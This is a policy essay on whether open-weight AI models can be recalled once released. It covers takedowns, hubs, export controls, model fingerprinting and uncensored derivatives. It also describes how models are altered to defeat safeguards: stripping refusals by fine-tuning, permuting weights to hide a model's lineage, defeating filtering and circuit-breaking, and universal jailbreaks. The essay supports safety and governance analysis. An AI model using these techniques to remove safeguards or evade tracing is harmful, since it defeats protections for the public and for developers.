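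| No wide-scale harm to society (Presser, on the llama-dl page) | Consistent with the public record so far |

People did misuse LLaMA in smaller ways. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a software engineer and 4chan user named Alfredo Ortega turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot, which users then prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said the copy was a legitimate download. The US Senate letter, sent three months after the leak, cited people using the model to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. It also mentioned false and troubling answers from Stanford's Alpaca demonstration. The reports of Chinese military use date from 2024, when Meta was already publishing the Llama family openly, so it is hard to blame the leak for that use.

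The lack of documented cases is weak evidence about small-scale harm, because people can't tell from a phishing email which model wrote it, and a victim may never suspect that AI was involved. It is stronger evidence against harm on a very large scale. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators have a 0.5% chance of tracing any one criminal campaign to LLaMA and reporting it. If there were ten campaigns, the chance that none would come to light is 0.995 to the tenth power, or about 95%. If there were 1,000, it falls to about 0.7%. The second figure holds only if people were looking for such cases and each investigation had an independent chance of success. Neither condition is certain, so the lack of reports is evidence against widespread LLaMA-written crime but doesn't rule it out.

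Even an increase in spam during 2023 would not have shown that the leak was responsible. Criminals could also use ChatGPT, and the senators cited its use for phishing and malware. Earlier open models such as GPT-NeoX-20B could also write passable text. To measure the leak's marginal risk, investigators would have to find crimes that people committed with LLaMA and could not have committed nearly as well with other tools. They would also have to look mainly at the four and a half months before Llama 2 came out, since after that a criminal could legally download a better model.

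Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers who were sceptical of the warnings at the time, observed that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use and that there seemed to be no documented cases. Their scepticism has held up well for LLaMA, but LLaMA was a weak model by current standards, and its record is little guide to models that can find software flaws or carry out long tasks on their own. Presser, who did as much as anyone to spread LLaMA, also expected the risk to change with time. He wrote on the restored llama-dl page that giving everyone such models might become dangerous within the following ten years, but that "we're not there yet".

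### When gated release becomes open release

Meta shared LLaMA's weights with approved researchers instead of only hosting the model or publishing the weights, and a single recipient was enough to make them public. Keeping the files private, like recalling them after a leak, requires every holder to cooperate. Suppose that each approved researcher has a 99.9% chance of keeping the files private, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 2% with 20 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. Meta has not said how many people it approved.

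A developer can try to make each recipient more careful. Meta's personal download links may have helped, and Presser expected the company to identify the leaker by checking which link was in the torrent. The prospect of being caught may deter some people. But identifying a leaker afterwards does not recover the files, and it does not protect against a recipient whose computer is hacked or who shares a folder by mistake.

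The senators asked about the alternative of giving researchers access on Meta's servers. This would have kept the weights in one place but ruled out some of the research that Meta wanted to encourage. A developer that sends complete copies to hundreds of outsiders needs to decide beforehand whether it could accept everyone having the model, because any one of those outsiders can make it public.

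## Mirrors, takedowns and legal powers of recall

Meta sent takedown notices to two websites in 2023, but the leaked LLaMA files were also on a torrent and in private storage. Anyone trying to recall a popular open model today would face many more kinds of holder. Some would comply with a lawyer's letter, while others would give up the files only if police seized their computers.

### Where the copies are

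Most people get open weights from a hub, a website that stores models for anyone to download. Tse and colleagues name Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, a Chinese hub run by Alibaba. The developer's page is often one of many sources, because other users re-upload the original, compress it for smaller machines or publish derivatives.

Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). If Alibaba deleted its original files, the derivatives' pages would stay up. Some derivatives are only adapters, small files of changes that work in combination with the original weights, so their users would need to find another copy of the original. The others are complete models and would work without it.

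Companies in other countries usually set up mirrors to serve local users whose connection to the main hub is slow or blocked. Doing so also puts a copy of the weights under a different legal system. Torrents add more copies, which people can find with a magnet link, a line of text short enough to email.

Cloud companies hold copies too. Some run popular open models and charge customers for each request. Others rent out computers on which customers can load whatever models they like.

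The remaining copies are on private disks in homes, universities, companies and ministries. Cheung and Wang explain that having the weights lets Chinese government, financial and military users run a model offline on classified data, with no foreign provider able to cut them off. Other governments have similar reasons. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen, and in July 2026 29 countries became founding members of a Shanghai-based organisation through which China offers developing countries access to its models. A government that adopted open weights to avoid depending on a foreign supplier is unlikely to delete them at a foreign supplier's request.

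### What a notice, a new licence or a court order can reach

A developer can delete its own page at any time. To remove copies elsewhere, it needs someone else to cooperate, and its options depend on where each copy is.

| Where the copy is | Takedown notice | Change of licence | Court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hub | Often works quickly if the sender has legal grounds or the hub's rules forbid the model | Affects new downloads from the developer's page | Works if the hub has offices or assets in the country |
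| Hub in another country | Depends on local law and the hub's goodwill | Little effect | Usually needs a local court to cooperate |
| Torrent | Can remove listings from websites but leaves the shared files | No practical effect | Reaches people one at a time, once someone identifies them |
| Company running the model for customers | Often works, for the same reasons as with a hub | Matters if the company wants the developer's next model | Works where the company does business |
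| Private disk | Works only if the sender knows the holder and the holder complies | No practical effect | The same, and someone has to check that the holder obeyed |

A copyright takedown notice requires an infringement, but many developers have released their models under licences that permit copying. The Apache 2.0 licence, a common choice for open models, grants everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy and redistribute the work as long as they follow its terms, so anyone who does so may upload the model again. In 2023, by contrast, Meta could cite LLaMA's restrictive licence.

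A developer that regrets a permissive licence can put stricter terms on its next model or keep the weights private. Alibaba withheld the weights of the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6, offering it only through its own servers, but returned to open weights for its top models with Qwen 3.8. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the most likely motive for withholding the weights was commercial, since Alibaba also sells cloud services. Withholding them did not affect the Qwen models that people already had.

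Tse and colleagues note that people who upload derivatives of a model to a hub do not reliably carry over the restrictions on use in the original's licence. Someone who downloads a copy of a copy may therefore never see the developer's terms.

### What a takedown is worth

As few as ten surviving copies out of a thousand can restore the whole supply of a model. Bengio and colleagues still regard removal from hubs as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. This is plausible, but they cite one reference for it and don't estimate how many people a takedown deters.

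Takedowns are useless as recall, but they can still reduce misuse, and the size of the reduction depends on who does the harm. Imagine 1,000 people who would misuse a certain model if it were easy to find. Of these, 950 are casual and 50 are determined. A takedown makes 80% of the casual group give up, but only 10% of the determined group:

| | Before the takedown | After the takedown | Reduction |
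|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 950 | 190 | 80% |
| Determined misusers | 50 | 45 | 10% |
| All misusers | 1,000 | 235 | 76.5% |
| Total harm, if a determined misuser does as much as a casual one | 1,000 | 235 | 76.5% |
| Total harm, if a determined misuser does 100 times as much | 5,950 | 4,690 | 21% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A takedown helps most against harms that many people commit on impulse, such as making a fake nude picture of a classmate. It helps much less against harms such as weapon design, where almost all the danger comes from a few people who would willingly spend a weekend looking for the file.

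Delay also has some value. If a developer discovers that its model is unusually good at finding flaws in a widely used program, a takedown that slows the model's spread by a week gives the program's maker an extra week to fix them. A takedown helps most in the first hours after release, when few people have finished downloading the model. It also helps more with large models, because downloading a terabyte over a slow torrent is inconvenient.

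Takedowns also harm honest users. People find instructions, warnings and corrected versions on the developer's page. When it disappears, they turn to copies from strangers, who may have altered the model or packaged it with malicious code. If a fault is minor, it may be better for the developer to leave the page up, add a warning and replace the file for those willing to update.

### Hardware and hosts

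A takedown makes a model harder to find. The largest models are also hard to run because the hardware is expensive. A senior engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models therefore changes little. Most people, the engineer argued, lack the computing power to use them on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and the United States, which has that power, already has stronger models.

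That argument comes from someone whose employer publishes models, and it is about threats to a large state. A criminal who wants to break into one hospital may not need to run the model at scale or own any hardware. The price of the hardware stops far more people from buying such a system than from renting one briefly. Renting the 64 cards that Moonshot recommends as a minimum for Kimi K3 would cost $1,920 for ten hours, at an illustrative rate of $3 per card per hour.

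But renting involves another company, which then has a chance to step in. Tse and colleagues describe distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control after a release, because they can check who their customers are and watch for abuse when the developer no longer can. If developers discover after publication that a model is too dangerous, Tse and colleagues expect the response to come from these platforms and companies.

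How much a company can see depends on what it sells. A company that runs Kimi K3 for its customers has much the same controls over that service as a developer has over a model it hosts. A company that rents out bare machines knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. It usually does not know which model is running or what the customer is asking it, and many customers choose this kind of service for that privacy.

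Developers may have some influence over the companies that run their models. Webster says that Moonshot, and then Alibaba, have sought a share of the revenue that outside companies earn from running their models. A developer with such contracts would also have a list of its largest hosts and could ask them all to install a fix or drop a model on the same day, although the list would not include hosts that ignore the licence.

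These controls work best against people who have the skill to misuse a large model and can afford to rent hardware but not buy it. They do little to stop anyone with a private data centre, and nothing to stop people from running models small enough for a laptop. They also depend on hosts in many countries acting together, since a customer turned away by one company can try another.

### Recognising a copy

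A hub or host that agrees to stop supplying a model first has to recognise it. A checksum easily identifies exact copies, but it misses every derivative and any copy altered slightly to avoid detection.

Investigators can compare the weights themselves. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a derivative resembles its parent much more than it resembles any unrelated model. Tse and colleagues describe methods that use these similarities to infer which base model a variant came from, and a proposal to map public repositories into a searchable atlas of models and their descendants.

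People can disguise the resemblance without spoiling the model. In simplified form, part of a neural network takes an input *x*, multiplies it by a grid of weights *W*₁, applies a simple function *f* to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second grid *W*₂. If *P* is a matrix that puts the intermediate numbers in a different order, and *P*ᵀ is the matrix that puts them back, then

*W*₂ *f*(*W*₁*x*) = (*W*₂*P*ᵀ) *f*(*PW*₁*x*)

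The two sides give the same output for every input, although the grids *PW*₁ and *W*₂*P*ᵀ look nothing like *W*₁ and *W*₂ when compared number by number. An investigator who expects this trick can use a comparison that ignores the order, but the person hiding the model can then make further changes.

Developers can also mark a model before they release it. They can put a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, into the weights, or train the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question, which is called a fingerprint. A developer can then ask a suspicious online service the question to test for the fingerprint, without seeing the service's files. Further training may remove the fingerprint, and a host that learns the question can block it.

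Tse and colleagues conclude that people can, with some effort, defeat methods that trace a model's ancestry or watermark its weights, but that these methods still make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards. A separate kind of watermark, placed in a model's text or pictures, can link a harmful image to the model that made it. It does not show where the copy of the model is, and someone running the model privately can often turn it off.

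Even a good test for a model's descendants raises many false alarms when few of the models tested are descendants. A hub might host a million models, of which 500 descend from one that it has agreed to remove. A test that catches 95% of the descendants and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other models would flag 475 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so the hub would need a second check before deleting anything. No test can detect a copy that its owner never uploads or offers to the public.

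### The European Union's power to order a recall

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could enforce the rules for these models from August 2026. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

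The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems, the products that companies build around models, but the definitions show what lawmakers had in mind. Withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from reaching new customers. Recall aims to get it back from those who already have it, take it out of service or disable it. A company that hosts its model could do both by switching off access for European users. A company that has published the weights could attempt a recall by deleting its own pages, asking hubs to remove other copies and telling users to stop, but this might not work. The threat of a fine gives the company a reason to try hard, but it still could not delete files on other people's computers.

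The Commission might also pursue people who alter a model. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider under the European rules if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so most people who do it would fall well below the threshold.

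The Commission's power to demand a recall may therefore matter most before a release. A company with large European sales has to consider that it could later be told to recall a model and be unable to, so it might keep the weights private or test the model more thoroughly. A developer with no business in Europe has much less to lose.

### American export controls

American export controls have so far exempted published weights. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule did not apply to weights that a developer had already published. Under export law, weights are published if they are available to the public without restrictions on their further distribution. Cheung and Wang recount that the government rescinded the rule two days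 before it was due to take effect and did not replace it. They concluded in August 2026 that Washington had no legal tool for controlling model weights.

Oddly, under the exemption, sending a powerful closed model's weights to one foreign company would have required a licence, but publishing them worldwide would have put them outside the rule. There is a practical case for this, since a licence cannot keep weights from foreigners who can already download them. But it means that the rule could not have applied to any open model already in circulation.

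Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. Hosts are an obvious place to apply them. In June 2026, a government order on two hosted Anthropic models led the company to switch them off worldwide. In September, Lawfare reported that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The administration was also considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which restricts foreign organisations' access to American goods and technology.

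Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to build its next model, but anyone with Kimi K3 could go on using it. Liability for hosts would go further than any other American measure discussed so far, because Hugging Face and several of the largest cloud companies are American. If they all removed Kimi K3, the takedown would be unusually large, but people could still get the model from a foreign hub or a torrent and run it on their own machines or a foreign company's. Researchers and businesses that use the model lawfully would also lose access through these American companies, which helps explain why Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

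The First Amendment, which protects speech, may limit what the US government can do about model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include safeguards for speech in case they do.

### China's draft export controls

China's government has more control over its developers, and many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop them from publishing weights, by legal or other means. Webster also infers from the release of models such as Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

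In mid-2026, Chinese officials began to discuss which AI technology developers should be allowed to publish. At a roundtable convened in May by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic technology, while frontier technology would go through a security assessment and export controls. In principle, they could not publish the most sensitive technology at all. The government held closed-door talks in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, and that the options went as far as barring the public release of the most advanced models.

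On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's explanation, reproduced in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), gives an example of each. Companies could not export technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would need a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities.

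The draft would not apply to published weights, because the ministry proposes to exclude technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministry also promises automatic licences for new open-source releases of AI technology, so that developers can export it almost as soon as they file the paperwork. This is much milder than the bans discussed in the summer, but the filing would still tell officials about a release beforehand and give them a chance to object.

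The draft also excludes hosted access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying models containing restricted technology abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American government, by contrast, has exempted published weights and acted against hosted models. China's approach better matches what can be reversed, since a company can end hosted access later but cannot recall published weights.

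Exporters had to start registering certain technology transfers on the day the draft appeared, and the public could comment until 15 November. The final version may be stricter or looser, but a Chinese ban on exporting weights could at most stop Chinese companies from supplying more copies. It would have no force over copies already in other countries, such as one on a server in Brazil.

Chinese officials may think it is safe to wait. Webster reports that some Chinese experts think American companies, whose models are roughly six months ahead, will probably run into any extraordinary dangers first, which would leave time to block later Chinese releases. That plan requires officials to recognise a dangerous model before its developer publishes it. CNAS, a research organisation in Washington, warns that nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably, so officials may misjudge some models,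 and a model approved by mistake would spread around the world.

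## Altered versions with the safeguards removed

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can build altered versions of the model. Many of these versions are useful, such as one that works better in a minority language, but others exist because somebody wanted the model without its safeguards. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove safeguards that the developer added after training.

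The model that a developer tests on release day may therefore be much safer than the versions some people will use. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of its weights. They would also set the danger threshold lower than for a hosted model, partly because a release reaches every kind of user at once. Someone without the skill to alter a model can download a version altered by someone more skilled. Tse and colleagues add that larger models have a wider gap between what they can do with and without their safeguards.

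### How many altered versions are public

The most detailed count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company found 12,360 Hugging Face pages, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, that had to do with removing safeguards:

| What the page offers | Number of pages |
|---|---|
| An original altered model | 3,471 |
| A compressed copy of an altered model | 8,164 |
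| A merger of an altered model with other models | 547 |
| A dataset for altering models | 178 |

10a Labs looked for altered models on Hugging Face by searching for 55 telltale terms, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and going through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This turned up 17,727 pages. An AI model sorted them and discarded about 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The search did not cover other hubs or private copies, and it probably missed some altered models whose pages do not identify them as altered.

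Not counting compressed copies, people published about 89 altered models a month until the autumn of 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, when automation had reduced the skill required. Other users then made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each one, mostly so that it would run on ordinary computers. Most people who altered a model did not compress it themselves, and deleting the altered model did not remove the compressed copies.

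*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of AI in cybercrime, identified 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The altered models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, though far fewer people downloaded them because many downloads were repeats.

Downloads are also spread unevenly across models, which the average doesn't show. The tenth most popular model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least a seventh of the total. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found a similar concentration in a separate collection of 8,608 altered models, where 20 providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads.

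These counts measure supply and interest, but they are little evidence of how people use the models in private. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, describes a demonstration of altered models for members of Congress in April 2026. Anyone can download such software from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are public websites, although Representative Andy Ogles said after the demonstration that it was available on "kind of the black market".

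10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub built on altered models and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking. The other three-quarters, including many general chatbots, could be used for good or bad purposes. It is not possible to tell from a program's description whether anyone has used it successfully. The evidence of actual harm is much clearer for images. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, state that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

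### Testing the version an attacker would make

A developer can estimate what attackers will be able to do with its model by first trying to make the same alterations itself. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the larger model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI kept these versions private.

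OpenAI's staff imagined a highly skilled attacker who had a computing budget of more than a million dollars but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They could plausibly stand in for such an attacker because OpenAI's training methods were among the best available. They compared their altered versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

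The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. Extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. On five simulated computer networks, every model OpenAI tested failed completely unless it received hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model had not reached the High threshold in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

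These results are good evidence that few outsiders could have made gpt-oss reach that threshold in August 2025. They are much better evidence than a list of harmful requests that the released model refuses, because an attacker would not use that model. But OpenAI set the threshold itself and ran most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may not have reached the worst case, since their training material was limited and their version had only simple tools.

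OpenAI also considered how much gpt-oss would add to the open models people already had. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. The altered version generally scored higher than the other open models, but Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerates its lead.

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A company about to publish weights it cannot recall therefore has to decide how much to trust the tests it has run.

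### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If the worst-case version of a model is too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private or train a model that lacks the dangerous ability. Someone who downloads the weights can remove the model's refusals and use the knowledge it already has, but has to train it on anything it never learned.

Developers train language models on hundreds of billions of words or more, so people cannot find and remove all the dangerous parts by hand. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) automated the search for documents about biological threats. A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen", and kept the other 92% or so. In one version of the experiment, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In another, a small AI model examined the flagged documents in the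 last stage of training and kept nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered text. They tested biological knowledge with questions about facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer would score 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also made a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models scored close to chance on that version, with no visible loss of ability in other subjects.

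The researchers compared filtering with circuit-breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training to scramble a model's processing of chosen topics. They tried to defeat both defences in several ways:

| What the researchers did | Filtered training data | Circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the questions directly | Low scores | Low scores |
| Trained the model further on unrelated text | Scores stayed low | The safeguard soon failed |
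| Trained it further on the missing biology | Largely resisted for 10,000 steps | Failed far sooner |
| Supplied a passage containing the answer | The model used the passage | Largely resisted |
| Combined biology training with a supplied passage | Failed | Failed |

A step is one round of adjustments to the weights, and the 10,000 steps covered about 300 million tokens, or pieces of words. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the attempt took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think the real obstacle is finding good material to train on. The specialist documents and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to obtain.

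The filtered models can still use the missing information if a user or a search tool supplies it, which matters because many AI systems can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that when the information is so easy to find, an attacker could read it without the model's help. This is reasonable for a single fact, but less convincing for a long project in which the model explains several papers, connects them and spots the user's mistakes. Circuit-breaking made supplied passages less useful to the model, so combining it with filtering helps, although neither defence withstood the final test in the table, alone or combined.

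The experiment shows that filtering can keep a narrow set of facts out of a small model, and that this is much harder to undo than training a model to refuse. It does not show that filtering would work as well on a leading model, which might infer the missing facts from general biology. The models tested performed well below others of their size, and the test questions covered knowledge, not the practical skill of making a weapon.

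Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data to make models less abusive or less willing to help with harmful requests, with mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a model can pick up rudeness from almost anywhere.

Removing only some of the biology material from a model's training data may achieve very little. OpenAI removed about half of the material in several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this reduction, and found that the two models scored about the same on biology. Plenty of material was left to learn from, and the same facts probably appeared in more than one place.

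Hacking skills are harder to filter out than knowledge of biology because they overlap with ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a software flaw has much of the knowledge needed to exploit it, and developers want to keep programming skills because customers pay for them. Moonshot nevertheless removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

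Moonshot's filtering lowered the model's test score from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. This removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the model the company published was still far better at hacking than its earlier release. The result shows that a commercial developer can reduce a dangerous skill in a leading model and still have a product that competes with the best. The lower score does not establish that real attacks became less likely, since a person who can try repeatedly may hardly notice the difference.

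The lower score also does not measure how easily someone could restore the lost skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in Moonshot's later training. If Moonshot filtered only that later training, the model kept whatever the base had already learned about hacking. Outsiders can check the 81% score by testing the published weights, but not the 90.5% score, because Moonshot did not publish the version that earned it.

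Filtering removes knowledge that vaccine researchers and security engineers could use. AE Studio, an American software company, and Anthropic have researched modular training as a way to reduce that loss. This method confines a dangerous subject to separate parts of the model during training. The developer could then keep those parts in the hosted model, where it can check who is using them, and delete them from the published weights, without having to train two models.

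Tse and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this kind of separation only at small scale. Those results make the approach worth pursuing, but a developer could not yet rely on it for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. Knowledge about viruses may spread into the parts that deal with ordinary biology, where it would remain after a module was deleted. A user could still supply missing information, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. The developer would also have to protect the deleted parts from theft, because anyone who obtained them could put them back into the public model.

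### Capabilities that grow after release

A released model can become more capable even if outsiders learn nothing more about how it was originally trained. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI progress increasingly comes from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power to work out an answer. As these techniques become public, anyone with the weights can apply them to an old model.

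The two Kimi models show how large the effect can be. After Kimi K3's release, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how well it could turn software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and NIST found it better than the most capable open-weight hacking model of June 2026. On a separate test used by Moonshot, it scored 33%. By October, further training on the same base had produced a version that scored 90.5% on Moonshot's test. People who had downloaded Kimi K3 already had the base for a much stronger hacking model than either of its scores suggested.

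They may not have had the means to build it. Maier reports that Moonshot used substantially more computing power for the additional training, which covered hundreds of kinds of task. A rival AI company or a government might be able to do the same. A lone criminal could not, but could wait for someone else to publish the result, as Moonshot did in November in a slightly weakened form.

Some improvements require no change to the weights. LLaMA became more useful within days of its leak because one user found better settings. A person can also run a model many times and keep the best result. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking problems if given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts would attract attention on a live network, but an attacker searching a copy of a program for flaws can try as often as their budget allows. As computing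 gets cheaper, the same budget buys more attempts.

Developers can allow for these gains by leaving a margin. Suppose a company won't publish a model if its worst-case version scores above 60 on some test, and that version of its new model scores 45. If outsiders' methods improve the score by 10 points a year, the published model will exceed 60 after 18 months. A company that only hosted the model could test it again each year and withdraw it in time, but one that publishes the weights has to guess the rate of improvement beforehand. This is difficult because improvements can come suddenly, as they did between the two Kimi models.

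Nobody can modify released carbon dioxide to make it trap more heat, because its ability to trap heat comes from the structure of its molecules. The effect of an extra tonne does depend on how much carbon dioxide is already in the air, but scientists can calculate the change, and the effect is currently shrinking. An extra tonne in 2026 traps about 9% less heat than it would have in 2010.

A power company can therefore estimate the warming from its emissions much more confidently than an AI developer can estimate the eventual abilities of its published weights, which depend on what other people invent. The total harm from the warming is still uncertain, since it depends on where people live and how well they adapt.

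### Who is responsible for an altered version

If two power stations emit equal amounts of carbon dioxide, each is responsible for half of their combined warming. Responsibility for harm done with an altered model is harder to divide because several parties contribute in different ways. 10a Labs describes a case in which a commercial AI service paid an independent producer to make an altered version of another company's open model. Other users then repackaged it 73 times. If a fraudster used one of those copies, the original developer, the producer, the service, the user who repackaged it and the website that hosted it would all have played some part in the fraud.

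Holding people responsible for removing safeguards is often impractical, even though they do it deliberately. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers of altered models on Hugging Face, 61% of whom had published only one. Many use pseudonyms and live in different countries. Removing refusals also takes too little computing power for the European rules to treat most of these producers as new providers. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible for harmful alterations.

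There is a good case for giving the original developer part of the responsibility. Thousands of altered versions are already public, so a company that publishes a popular model can be almost certain that somebody will remove its safeguards. Only the company can prevent all the derivatives at once, by not publishing the weights. If it could escape responsibility by pointing to refusals it knows people will remove, it would have little reason to test anything else.

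But if a developer had to answer for everything that anyone made from its weights, hardly anyone would publish a model, even one that would do far more good than harm. A company cannot foresee every later training method, and it did not choose to commit the fraud. It would be fairer to judge a developer by what it could reasonably have known on release day. A developer that built a worst-case version, found it dangerous and published the weights anyway would bear much more of the blame than one whose careful tests had found nothing alarming. Avoiding such tests so as not to know would also count against a developer.

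People can also remove safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own records might make it less safe without realising. The developer can warn users of this risk when it publishes the weights, but only the hospital can test the version its doctors will use.

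## How the danger of a released model changes with time

A published model's weights stay the same, but the harm that people can do with it depends on changing conditions, such as what other models they could use and how well their targets have prepared. The model might become harmless within a year, stay dangerous for decades, or grow more dangerous as people find better ways to use it.

### Why an old model may stop mattering

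The argument from obsolescence is that developers soon publish better models, so an old one gives criminals little that they could not get elsewhere. Open models with hacking skills fit this pattern well in 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the strongest in June. NIST then rated Kimi K3 above it, GLM-5.3 had taken first place by September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may have passed GLM-5.3 in November. By December, an attacker who could run any of these models had little reason to choose GLM-5.2, just as few people needed the leaked LLaMA once Llama 2 was out.

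Deleting every copy of GLM-5.2 would therefore achieve little now. The danger hasn't necessarily fallen, because GLM-5.2 became less important only when attackers got something better.

An open model stays useful to criminals after a better hosted model appears, because the company hosting the better one can refuse their requests and close their accounts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish that part of the test. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe therefore worries more about a model that criminals can run in private than about a stronger one on a company's servers.

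Hosted models are still a partial substitute for released ones, because people find ways around their safeguards too. The Next Web mentions that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in hosted models from xAI and Google. A universal jailbreak is a trick that defeats a model's refusals on almost any subject.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If a hosted model can do something dangerous today, an open model will probably be able to do it after some delay. Estimates of that delay help show how soon each generation of open models will become obsolete and how much warning people get of what the next generation will be able to do.

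Raschka measures how far an open model lags behind proprietary ones by finding the first publicly available proprietary model that scored as high on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

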